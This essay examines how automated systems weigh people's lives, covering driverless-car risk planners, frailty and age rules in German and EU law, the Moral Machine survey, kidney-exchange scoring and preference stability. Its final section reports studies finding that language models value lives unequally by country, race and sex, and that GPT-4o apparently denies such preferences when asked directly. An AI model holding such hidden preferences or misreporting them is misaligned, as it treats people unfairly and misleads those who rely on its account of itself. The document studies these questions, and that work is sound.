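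The planner first discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, such as overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road when the car could stay behind. It then chooses the remaining path with the lowest total score, which includes journey time and discomfort as well as risk. If every path exceeds the maximum, it scores them on risk alone. The risk score has four terms, each with a weight that a designer has to set.

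| Term | How it changes the cost of a path |
|---|---|
| Total risk | Adds the average risk of everyone the car has detected |
| Equality | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of people |
| Worst-off person | Adds the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ |
| Responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk of people who helped to cause the danger |

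Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist as another car approaches. If it passes close to the cyclist, the risks are 2.0 in 10,000 for the cyclist and 0.2 each for the passenger and the oncoming driver. If it passes wide, the risks are 0.5 for the cyclist and 1.0 each for the other two. Passing close has the lower total risk, 2.4 against 2.5. But the average difference in risk between two people is 1.2 for passing close and only about 0.3 for passing wide, so with equal weights on total risk and equality, the car passes wide. The worst-off term makes no difference because the cyclist's injury is the greatest possible harm on either path.

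The size of γ can matter more than the weights. The worst-off term ignores probability, so a possible harm of 0.5 would overwhelm risks of about 1 in 10,000 unless γ made it smaller. A γ of about 13 would make the two similar in size. With a γ of 1, the car would try to avoid the worst possible injury almost regardless of how likely it was.

Averaging also makes 20 pedestrians who each face a given risk count the same as one pedestrian who faces it alone. The car would therefore accept as much risk per person to save a minute when 20 people were in danger as when one was, although the expected number of injuries would be 20 times as high. If only total risk counts, averaging does not change the choice between two paths, because both involve the same people and the path with the lower average risk also has the lower total.

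### Discounting the risk of people who break the rules

The responsibility term contains an explicit person weight. If the planner assigns someone a responsibility of 0.3, it removes 30 per cent of their risk from the total, so they count for 0.7 in that term. Geisslinger and colleagues keep responsibility below 1 so that everyone's safety counts for something. To assign responsibility, the planner works out where each road user could legally and physically go. A person bears some responsibility for a collision if they could reach the place where it would happen only by breaking traffic rules. The planner also removes a small share of the risk to everyone in a motor vehicle, based on the vehicle's mass and however well the driver behaves, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road.

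The argument for this is that careful people should not have to bear risks that others create, and that pedestrians might otherwise learn to step in front of cars that always stop. This approach settles how to treat jaywalkers, which the German Act leaves open, but the software has too little information to apply it fairly. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that someone may run into the road out of carelessness or to escape an attacker. A child who runs after a ball breaks the same rule as a careless adult. Most people would not want the planner to discount the child's risk, but to make an exception, the planner would have to recognise that the person is a child, which means distinguishing by age.

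### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recordings of real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which accounted only for the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which did not account for risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they examined the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both lowered risk for everyone compared with the standard one. The risk to the planner's own car was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower.

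The harm in the simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, but other road users as a whole suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute such differences between predicted risk and actual harm to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk model. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The term's effect on behaviour, which is a large part of the argument for including it, is therefore untested.

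Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner calculates risk only from its own car's viewpoint. A driver cannot predict what a car in their blind spot will do, even if that car's sensors detect the driver perfectly. Tolksdorf and colleagues also write that the planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt, but this seems wrong, because its harm formula depends on both parties' masses.

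Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to each road user, and it can minimise the car's own risk, other people's risk or the average of the two. In 683 scenarios, minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The planner that considered only other people did worst overall, because it put its own car in too much danger. These results also come from simulated traffic that did not react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car. They still suggest that a rule against putting passengers first need not add much to passengers' risk.

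### A car that predicts frailty

A planner that leaves out age misjudges the risk of injury, because a frail 80-year-old is easier to injure than a fit 30-year-old. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a 70-year-old pedestrian hit at 25 miles per hour has about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35. A manufacturer could make its predictions more accurate by adding age, or signs of frailty such as a walking stick. Kirchmair thought in 2023 that cars were far from recognising such traits, but today's vision models can guess a stranger's rough age from an image.

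Suppose a car has to drive between a 30-year-old on one side of a narrow street and an 80-year-old on the other. If hit, the younger has a 0.3 chance of dying and the older a 0.6 chance. The younger would otherwise live another 50 years and the older another eight. The table gives invented figures for three positions, per 10,000 such journeys.

| Position of the car | Collisions with the 30-year-old | Collisions with the 80-year-old | Deaths, if both are given the average chance of 0.45 | Deaths, using each person's own chance | Life-years lost |
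|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 39.6 |
| Closer to the 30-year-old | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.98 | 1.68 | 53.8 |
| Closer to the 80-year-old | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.98 | 2.28 | 33.4 |

A car that ignores frailty drives midway between the older and the younger person. If it uses frailty to minimise deaths, it moves towards the younger person, and if it minimises lost life-years, it moves towards the older one. All three approaches give each person equal weight. Using frailty to minimise deaths has the same effect as minimising collisions while counting a collision with the older person twice.

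A car that ignores frailty is not neutral either, because driving down the middle of the street exposes the older person to twice the younger one's risk of death. Age can also affect the chance of being hit, since a slow walker takes longer to cross, and no sensible rule would forbid a car from measuring walking speed.

### Whether frailty counts as a weight

The commission's wording is the strictest. Its Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on physical constitution, which includes frailty, so a car would break the rule if it moved towards the 30-year-old because the other pedestrian was frail. Section 1e forbids only weighting. A manufacturer could argue that its car gives every life the same weight and merely predicts who is likely to die, as a doctor does when choosing patients by their chance of survival.

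The 30-year-old could reply that this makes no practical difference, because somebody else's age has still raised their chance of being hit by 60 per cent. People accept something similar when a car leaves more room for a cyclist than for a van. But a van protects any driver, whereas frailty is a fact about the person, and section 1e was written to keep such facts out of the choice.

EU law is harder to interpret. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. It also forbids giving people inside the car priority over people outside it. But under the next paragraph, the car's strategy for avoiding collisions "should" take road users' vulnerability into account.

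If vulnerability refers only to how people travel, the ban and the vulnerability clause are compatible, and a planner like that of Geisslinger and colleagues could probably comply with both if its responsibility term were removed. Elsewhere, the regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, but it also requires the car to detect wheelchair users, whose way of travelling usually reveals a disability. If vulnerability includes frailty, the ban probably prevails when two people's lives are at stake, because it uses "shall not" while the vulnerability clause uses "should".

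Official guidance does not settle this. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), written for the Commission's research centre, contains no advice on emergency manoeuvres, and neither does a later addendum (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025).

A manufacturer could avoid most of the conflict by using frailty only when this harms nobody else. The car could slow down for the 80-year-old, which makes both pedestrians safer and delays its passenger by a few seconds. The software could first make a plan without frailty and record the risk to each person. It could then plan again with frailty and reject any path that put someone outside the car at more risk than the first plan did. In the example, the car could not move towards the 30-year-old, because that would raise their risk of death from 0.6 to 0.96 in 10,000. If the car cannot slow down, this restriction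 leads to 0.12 extra expected deaths per 10,000 journeys. That seems a modest increase in exchange for a rule that road users can understand, though it would be larger if the difference in frailty were larger.

### The case for sparing the younger person

Most respondents to the Moral Machine, the online survey about driverless cars, preferred to spare the young, which Rule 9 forbids. This preference is also the opposite of the frailty prediction's effect. One defence of it is Norman Daniels's argument that a lasting rule in favour of the young can treat everyone equally over a whole life.

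As in hospitals, the argument fails for people who are already old when the rule begins. It is also weaker on the roads because people are exposed to traffic at different ages. Someone who drives to work until retirement and then walks everywhere would get little protection from the rule when young and would lose protection when old.

Another defence is that counting life-years is not direct discrimination, because the car applies one measure to everyone and older people merely tend to score lower on it. This is more plausible for a doctor than for a car. A doctor may know that a 50-year-old patient has only a year to live and that a 75-year-old patient is in excellent health. A car can estimate a stranger's remaining years only from apparent age, so its life-years rule would be an age rule in practice. In Germany, counting life-years also conflicts with the 2006 ruling.

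Frailty and remaining years are both estimated from age, so anyone who accepts the frailty estimate because it is only a prediction should explain why remaining years are different. The best answer is that the frailty estimate is used to prevent as many deaths as possible, while the estimate of remaining years changes how much each death counts. That difference is real, but it won't satisfy the 30-year-old, who bears extra risk because of age when the software uses frailty, just as the 80-year-old does when it uses remaining years.

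### Rules outside Germany

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised the EU rules to open the way to unlimited sales of cars that park themselves, but left the ban on weighting people unchanged. While parking themselves, these cars may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid colliding with anyone in their path. At that speed, regulators can try to prevent situations in which a car must choose between two people.

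UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes a requirement that the car should try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. When several people are in danger, the software has to compare their likely injuries to do this, so manufacturers will again have to decide whether to include frailty in the comparison. The draft set no numerical limits and relied on manufacturers to show that their cars were free of unreasonable risk.

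Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on overall safety. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act itself has no equivalent of clause (c). A manufacturer could meet an overall safety target while shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians, or from one age group to another. Any protection against this would have to come from the principles or from equality law.

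The EU regulation contains a ban but leaves a similar gap. It suggests a possible target of one death per ten million hours of operation, which counts every death equally but does not limit how the deaths are distributed. When Kirchmair reviewed the law in 2023, the United States had no federal or state rule on such dilemmas. Sidley noted in March 2026 that there was still no federal regulation comparable to the EU's, and expected that the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law.

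## Weights taken from public opinion: the Moral Machine and kidney exchange

Several researchers have proposed that machines should take their weights from public opinion, such as the answers people gave to the Moral Machine's questions about driverless cars. They argue that philosophers disagree about whom to save, and that people may refuse to buy or share the roads with machines whose choices they find repugnant. Two teams have used survey answers to build demonstration programs, one that chooses between the possible victims of a crash and one that matches kidney patients with donors.

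### What the Moral Machine asked

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website chose which of two groups, each of up to five characters, a driverless car with failed brakes would kill. Each session had 13 such dilemmas.

One dilemma in each session was entirely random. The other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: people or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software also varied at random whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course. Because these details varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of one factor while the others averaged out:

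effect of age = share of choices that spared the younger group − share that spared the older group

The result was 0.49. Because one group always survived, this means visitors spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time and the older group about 25 per cent. Only the preferences for people over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong.

This number measures how often people favoured the young, not how much more they valued them. If everybody thought a child's life was worth 1 per cent more than an older person's, everybody would spare the child and the effect would reach its maximum of 1. The US survey in which people traded one 20-year-old against seven 60-year-olds comes closer to measuring a person weight.

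The preference for sparing the young also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three groups by how similar their answers were. The preference was much weaker in the "Eastern" group, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the "Southern" group, which is mostly Latin American. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that the Eastern group cared more about sparing law-abiding people than about sparing the young. In the Southern group, the preference for people of high social status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young. Spain belongs to the "Western" group and France to the Southern one, so a car that followed each group's average opinion would give older people less weight after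 crossing from Spain into France.

### Who answered and what they could not choose

The visitors selected themselves, and most of the 492,921 who gave personal details were young, educated men. Awad and colleagues found that age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to the answers, and that none of these traits reversed a preference. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show how people who would never visit such a website would have answered. The researchers warned policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

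The dilemmas also left out uncertainty. They specified who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car's planner mostly compares small risks. Inside Science reported a reply to this objection: over millions of ordinary traffic situations, either more cyclists or more passengers will die, so the same trade-offs appear in the statistics. That is a good reason to think the trade-offs are real, but it doesn't show that someone who would sacrifice an older person to save a child from certain death would also shift a small risk from the child to the older person.

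Visitors also could not tell the car to ignore age. Someone who wanted this could only try to answer as if they had not noticed the characters' ages.

### When people could choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether that missing option mattered in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They surveyed 2,352 people in the US and UK, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population. About half had to choose which group a car should save, as in the Moral Machine. The others could also say that the car should treat both groups equally.

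Among those forced to choose between women and men, 87.7 per cent saved women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it. About 80 per cent chose it when the choice was between children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every contrast except many lives versus few.

In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most of the 843 American participants still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans would rather allow a car on the road if it considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, than if it also considered age, gender and status.

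In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. In the first study, two of the three options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. A description such as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate and much less attractive. The rewording in the second study had already lowered support for equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

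The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common position for gender and fitness, but most people favoured the young. People had tended to save characters of high social status in the dilemmas, but when asked directly with the slider, they mostly wanted equality.

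The slider results are weaker evidence about age than they appear. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the dilemmas they had just answered, which may have discouraged people from moving it all the way to the middle. Still, the results from both methods suggest that few people would object to a car that ignored gender or status. The two methods give conflicting results on age, so a designer can find survey support for either an age weight or an exclusion rule.

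### From millions of answers to one rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used more than 18 million of the Moral Machine's comparisons, made by 1.3 million people, to build a program that can choose in situations nobody has voted on. It describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, male athletes or dogs are in a group. For each voter, the program estimates a coefficient for each number, multiplies the two and adds up the results to get a score. The voter's model then predicts:

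chance of preferring outcome A to outcome B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a 50 per cent chance and a difference of 1 into an 84 per cent chance.

The researchers then averaged each coefficient across all the voters, because a car in an emergency would have no time to run 1.3 million separate models. The car would use these averages to score each available outcome and pick the highest. The researchers proved that if the averaged model describes the voters correctly, the same option would be a winner under any voting method that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support.

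To see how much the averaging distorted the result, the researchers compared it with a count based on a sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. But this comparison does not test whether the individual models represent the people behind them, each of whom had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with invented voters, the method found the right winner only 84.3 per cent of the time when each voter gave 30 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error to cancel out over so many voters, and later researchers improved the predictions by using information from the other models to estimate each one.

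Averaging can select an option that most voters oppose. Suppose three people's models score a choice between saving one child and saving two older adults.

| Voter | Score for the child | Score for the two older adults | Chance of choosing the older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | almost 0% |
| Average score | 2.7 | 2 | |

Two of the three would probably save the older adults, but the averaged scores save the child. In this kind of model, coefficients grow when a person's answers are more predictable, so Carla's high score does not mean that she feels more strongly than the others. Someone who always follows one simple rule has more influence than someone who thinks about each case. The high rate of agreement suggests that averaging rarely overrode the majority in the Moral Machine data, though such reversals would be most likely where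 opinion was closely divided.

If everyone's coefficients are about the same size, averaging has a different fault. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a population with two groups and finds that the smaller group gets its way in less than its proportional share of the cases where the two disagree. For example, if 30 per cent of voters have priorities unrelated to everyone else's, they would get their way in about 26 per cent of these cases. Picking one voter's model at random for each decision would raise this to 30 per cent, but the car would then behave differently in identical situations.

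### Weights for kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors. Software searches for the best combination of swaps, often using weights chosen by a committee.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted to take these weights from the public. They first asked 100 people recruited online to name traits that should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Eighty answers favoured considering age and ten opposed it. The counts were 53 to 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 to 9 for general health. Having dependants came fourth, at 18 to 5. The researchers had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total.

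They used the top three traits to describe eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then chose between every possible pair, making 28 choices each. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches:

chance of choosing patient A over patient B = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won | Score |
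|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one drink a month | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | one drink a month | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | five drinks a day | none | 24% | 0.011 |
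| 70 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is about 14 times that of the otherwise identical 70-year-old. This means that about 93 per cent of people would choose the younger patient (1 divided by 1.07), not that they think the younger patient's life is worth 14 older ones. Noothigattu and colleagues considered this the main weakness of using such scores as weights, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that the scores need not be proportional to how important it is to save each patient.

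Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. They had never asked people to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another, so they had no basis for weighing the number of patients against their traits. Their program first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then chooses the set of that size with the highest total score.

The size of the scores can still matter when the program compares sets with the same number of patients. Suppose it can match either the first and last patients in the table or two patients like the second. The totals are 1.003 and 0.472, so it chooses the first set. The researchers also tried a version with almost equal scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The totals are then 1.993 and 1.998, so it chooses the second set. The two versions gave nearly the same results in simulations, so the order of the patients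 mattered far more than the gaps between their scores.

The simulations covered five years of daily matching, repeated 20 times. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the program used the scores. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them, patients like the first in the table found a match nearly twice as often as patients like the last. The scores raised the chances of the three highest-ranked kinds of patient and lowered those of the three lowest-ranked.

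The scores made little difference to patients who were easy to match. Almost all of the effect was on pairs in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, which have few possible partners. Ties were common among these patients, who already had the most trouble finding a kidney, so using person weights only to break ties was less cautious than it may sound. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, and thought that patients, donors and medical staff should help set any scores that were used in one.

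### How stable the answers are

Both teams questioned people only once. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People hardly ever changed their answers in cases where almost everyone agreed, but in controversial cases they departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

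Those studies had only 30 and 82 participants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session included 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

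The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the trend was weak. Some people relied on fewer traits over time, while others kept changing how much each trait mattered. Models trained on one person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

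Keswani and colleagues point out that a changed answer can have a good or a bad cause. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have thought harder about whether it is fair, or may just be tired. A designer who sees only the choices can't tell which happened, or whether to use the earlier answer or the later one. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several people changed their minds about whether a trait mattered while explaining their reasons, including two who did so about dependants.

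The average of people's answers can be stable even when individuals change theirs, but Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether it is. Random changes mostly cancel out in a large survey and leave the more popular option ahead, but they make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose 70 per cent of people really favour one patient and everyone gives the opposite answer 15 per cent of the time. The survey will then show 64 per cent support, and the ratio between the two patients' scores will fall from 2.3 to 1.8. Random changes therefore distort a ranking less than they distort a weight that depends on the exact size of a majority.

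### Majorities and discrimination law

Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and White characters. The results might have revealed a racial bias, but few people would conclude that cars should act on it. Savulescu and colleagues make a similar point about religion and nationality, and argue that a preference for one's own ethnic group should not influence policy, however many people share it.

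Both teams tried to keep unacceptable preferences out of their systems. Noothigattu and colleagues would use their program only when the law did not already determine the choice. In Germany, the program would therefore have to drop its separate coefficients for children and elderly people. Noothigattu and colleagues also doubted whether the data should include gender and profession. Freedman and colleagues asked the public which traits were acceptable before asking anyone to compare patients, and most people rejected race as a criterion.

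Asking respondents first which traits should count is a sensible precaution, but it protects people only from prejudices that they reject. Respondents supported using age by 80 to 10, even though many laws restrict its use. Public support is not a defence under the US Age Discrimination Act. The Act's exception for age limits set by statute is easier to justify than one for surveys would be, because legislators have to debate a rule in public and can be voted out.

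### Public panels and ethical theory

John Harris, the philosopher who objected to QALYs, dismissed the Moral Machine as useless for deciding how cars should behave. Savulescu and colleagues accept that popularity cannot make a policy right, but reject leaving the matter to philosophers. Ethical theories conflict, and philosophers, like the public, rely on intuitions that can shift with the wording of a question. In a democracy, public support is at least one reason for a policy.

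Letting each buyer choose a car's settings would not solve the problem. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 76 per cent of people preferred cars that would save the most lives. As buyers, however, they gave a median rating of 50 out of 100 to a car that would protect them and their families, and only 19 to one that would sacrifice them. A 2019 Project Syndicate commentary also opposed letting manufacturers compete on ethics, and called for societies to settle such rules uniformly and "as democratically as possible".

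Questioning fewer people more carefully can improve on a quick survey. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared possible deliveries, and many answered as many as 100 questions. Models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. The participants knew the work and would be affected by the results, but they were not deciding who would die.

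Citizens' panels also let members hear evidence and argue with one another. After deliberating this way, NICE's Citizens Council rejected the age weights that surveys tend to support. A panel of 30 can't represent every minority, and its conclusions may depend on which witnesses it hears. But its members have to give reasons, so others can check whether they rejected age weights after thinking about fairness or because they misunderstood the question.

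Savulescu and colleagues propose combining surveys, panels and ethical theory. Policymakers would first discard survey answers that came from unrepresentative samples or depended on wording, and would use citizens' juries to clarify what people meant. They would then compare the remaining preferences with several leading ethical theories. There would be a strong case for letting a preference shape policy if it fitted most of the theories, and no case if it fitted none, however popular it was.

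They tried this on the Moral Machine's results, using utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and a contractualist theory that asks what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. All three reject favouring women over men. Two of the three support saving the greater number, as the public does, so that preference passes. Age is harder, because the Kantian view forbids considering it and the other two may allow it. They suggest that a large difference, such as between a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old, might count, while a car choosing between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old might choose at random. For disability, they want better evidence on how particular conditions affect well-being.

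This procedure is better than following a majority, but its results depend on which theories the policymakers include and how strictly they apply the first step. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine's answers fairly robust, partly because people who saw only pictures answered like those who also read descriptions, but both groups faced the same forced choice. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat children and elderly people equally when they could, so the preference for the young has not clearly passed the first step. Policymakers following the procedure would need to ask about age again, in several wordings and with equal treatment as an option, before turning to ethical theory.

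## Life-and-death preferences found in language models

Language models can favour some people over others even though nobody surveyed the public or assigned weights to their lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, treated one life in Japan as equal to about ten in the United States. In October 2025 a blogger found larger gaps between racial groups in newer models. The sizes of these gaps depend so much on how the question is asked that they predict poorly what a model would do with real patients. But a simpler test, in which a model allocated places in health services, also found strong preferences by race and occupation.

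### How researchers measure an exchange rate

An *exchange rate* is the number of lives in one group that a model's fitted preferences treat as equal to one life in another. To estimate these rates, Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries from terminal illness. The models had to say which state of the world they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and with the outcomes in both orders, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter every time.

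They then estimated a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more often the model chooses it:

chance of choosing X over Y = Φ[(mean utility of X − mean utility of Y) / √(variance of X + variance of Y)]

Φ is the same function that the Moral Machine voting program used to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The variances allow for inconsistent answers. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each group:

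utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

Because of the logarithm, saving ten times as many people always adds the same amount of utility. The coefficient *a* measures how strongly the model responds to the number of people, and *b* is the utility of saving one person.

Suppose a model chooses between people in two invented countries, P and Q. Both curves have an *a* of 0.5, but *b* is 1.0 for P and 0.2 for Q.

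| People saved | Utility in country P | Utility in country Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.30 | 2.50 |

Saving one person in P has a utility of 1.0. Saving N people in Q has the same utility when 0.5 × ln(N) + 0.2 = 1.0, which gives N = e^1.6. The exchange rate is therefore about five lives in Q for one in P.

The choices behind that number can look less extreme. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model picks one person in P over one person in Q 79 per cent of the time. If *a* is now 0.25 for both countries, the model still picks the person in P 79 per cent of the time, but the exchange rate rises to e^3.2, or about 25. A large exchange rate can therefore come from strong favouritism, or from a model that responds very little to how many people are at stake.

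### GPT-4o's preferences by country

GPT-4o ranked Nigerian lives highest, followed by Pakistani and Indian lives, and ranked British and American lives lowest. It weighted one Nigerian life the same as roughly 20 American lives. In a separate comparison by religion, it weighted one atheist's life the same as about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

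The answers were fairly consistent. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. GPT-4o ranked outcomes in much the same order in seven languages and when the questions contained typing errors. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities therefore predict more than which lettered option a model picks, though a question about paintings is very different from triage.

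Nobody is known to have intended these preferences. Larger models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

The researchers also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated with a larger language model. For each question, the larger model simulated the votes of six Americans, with ages, occupations, incomes and other details drawn from census data. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the votes. On questions held back from training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly fell.

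The paper does not report exchange rates for the retrained model, so the experiment does not show that retraining made the model value lives more equally. The simulated citizens may also have reflected the preferences of the model that simulated them. Unlike members of NICE's Citizens Council, they voted without hearing witnesses or debating.

### The October 2025 rerun

The blogger Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one Black life about as much as eight White lives, and one South Asian life about as much as 18. OpenAI's GPT-5 valued lives in all the non-White groups almost equally, and a White life about a twentieth as much. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same result. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a woman's life about 1.5 times as much as a man's, and GPT-5 Mini more than four times as much. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued lives almost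 equally by both race and sex.

These differences suggest that developers can change such preferences, whether or not they mean to. Arctotherium guessed from the models' outputs that xAI had deliberately made Grok value lives equally and that the other companies had not intended their results.

The names of the groups also mattered. Among the immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least. The two terms largely describe the same people, so at least part of the exchange rate must come from the tone of the words. Hospital records would rarely use either term, so it is hard to know which result, if any, would apply to a patient.

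The rerun was a blog post that extended the earlier method to new groups and models, so any faults in that method also affect its results. The companies have since released newer models.

### How wording, reasoning and context change the rates

A critic reran the original experiments on GPT-4o with one change. The original options mentioned only who would be saved, while the new ones also stated who would die. For example, one option might save 600 Christians and let 500 Muslims die, and the other would do the reverse.

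| Exchange rate in GPT-4o | Original wording | With the deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist's life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the gap between them disappeared. GPT-4o may still have favoured Nigerians over Americans, but no single number describes how strongly.

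The critic suggested that the model had taken the original question to be about which piece of news was better. For example, news that somebody in Nigeria has survived malaria is plainly good. The same news about an American is more ambiguous, because malaria is rare in the United States and a case could mean an outbreak. Preferring the first piece of news would not mean valuing a Nigerian life more. The original paper's first author replied that the questions were about terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. This addresses the malaria example but does not explain why spelling out the deaths reduced the rate from 6.2 to 1.7.

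In the same discussion, the first author said that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, but gave no figures. If that is right, the published rates describe answers given without reasoning, and a model that reasons first may have very different weights or almost none. Answers given without reasoning would still matter wherever an operator turns reasoning off to save time, as the operator of a rescue drone might.

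Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the rates depend on what a model is doing when it chooses. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, either no task or one of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. After up to a few hundred words of reasoning, the models chose between two outcomes from a set of 50. This experiment and a second one, on how models rank countries, produced more than 1.2 million choices in total.

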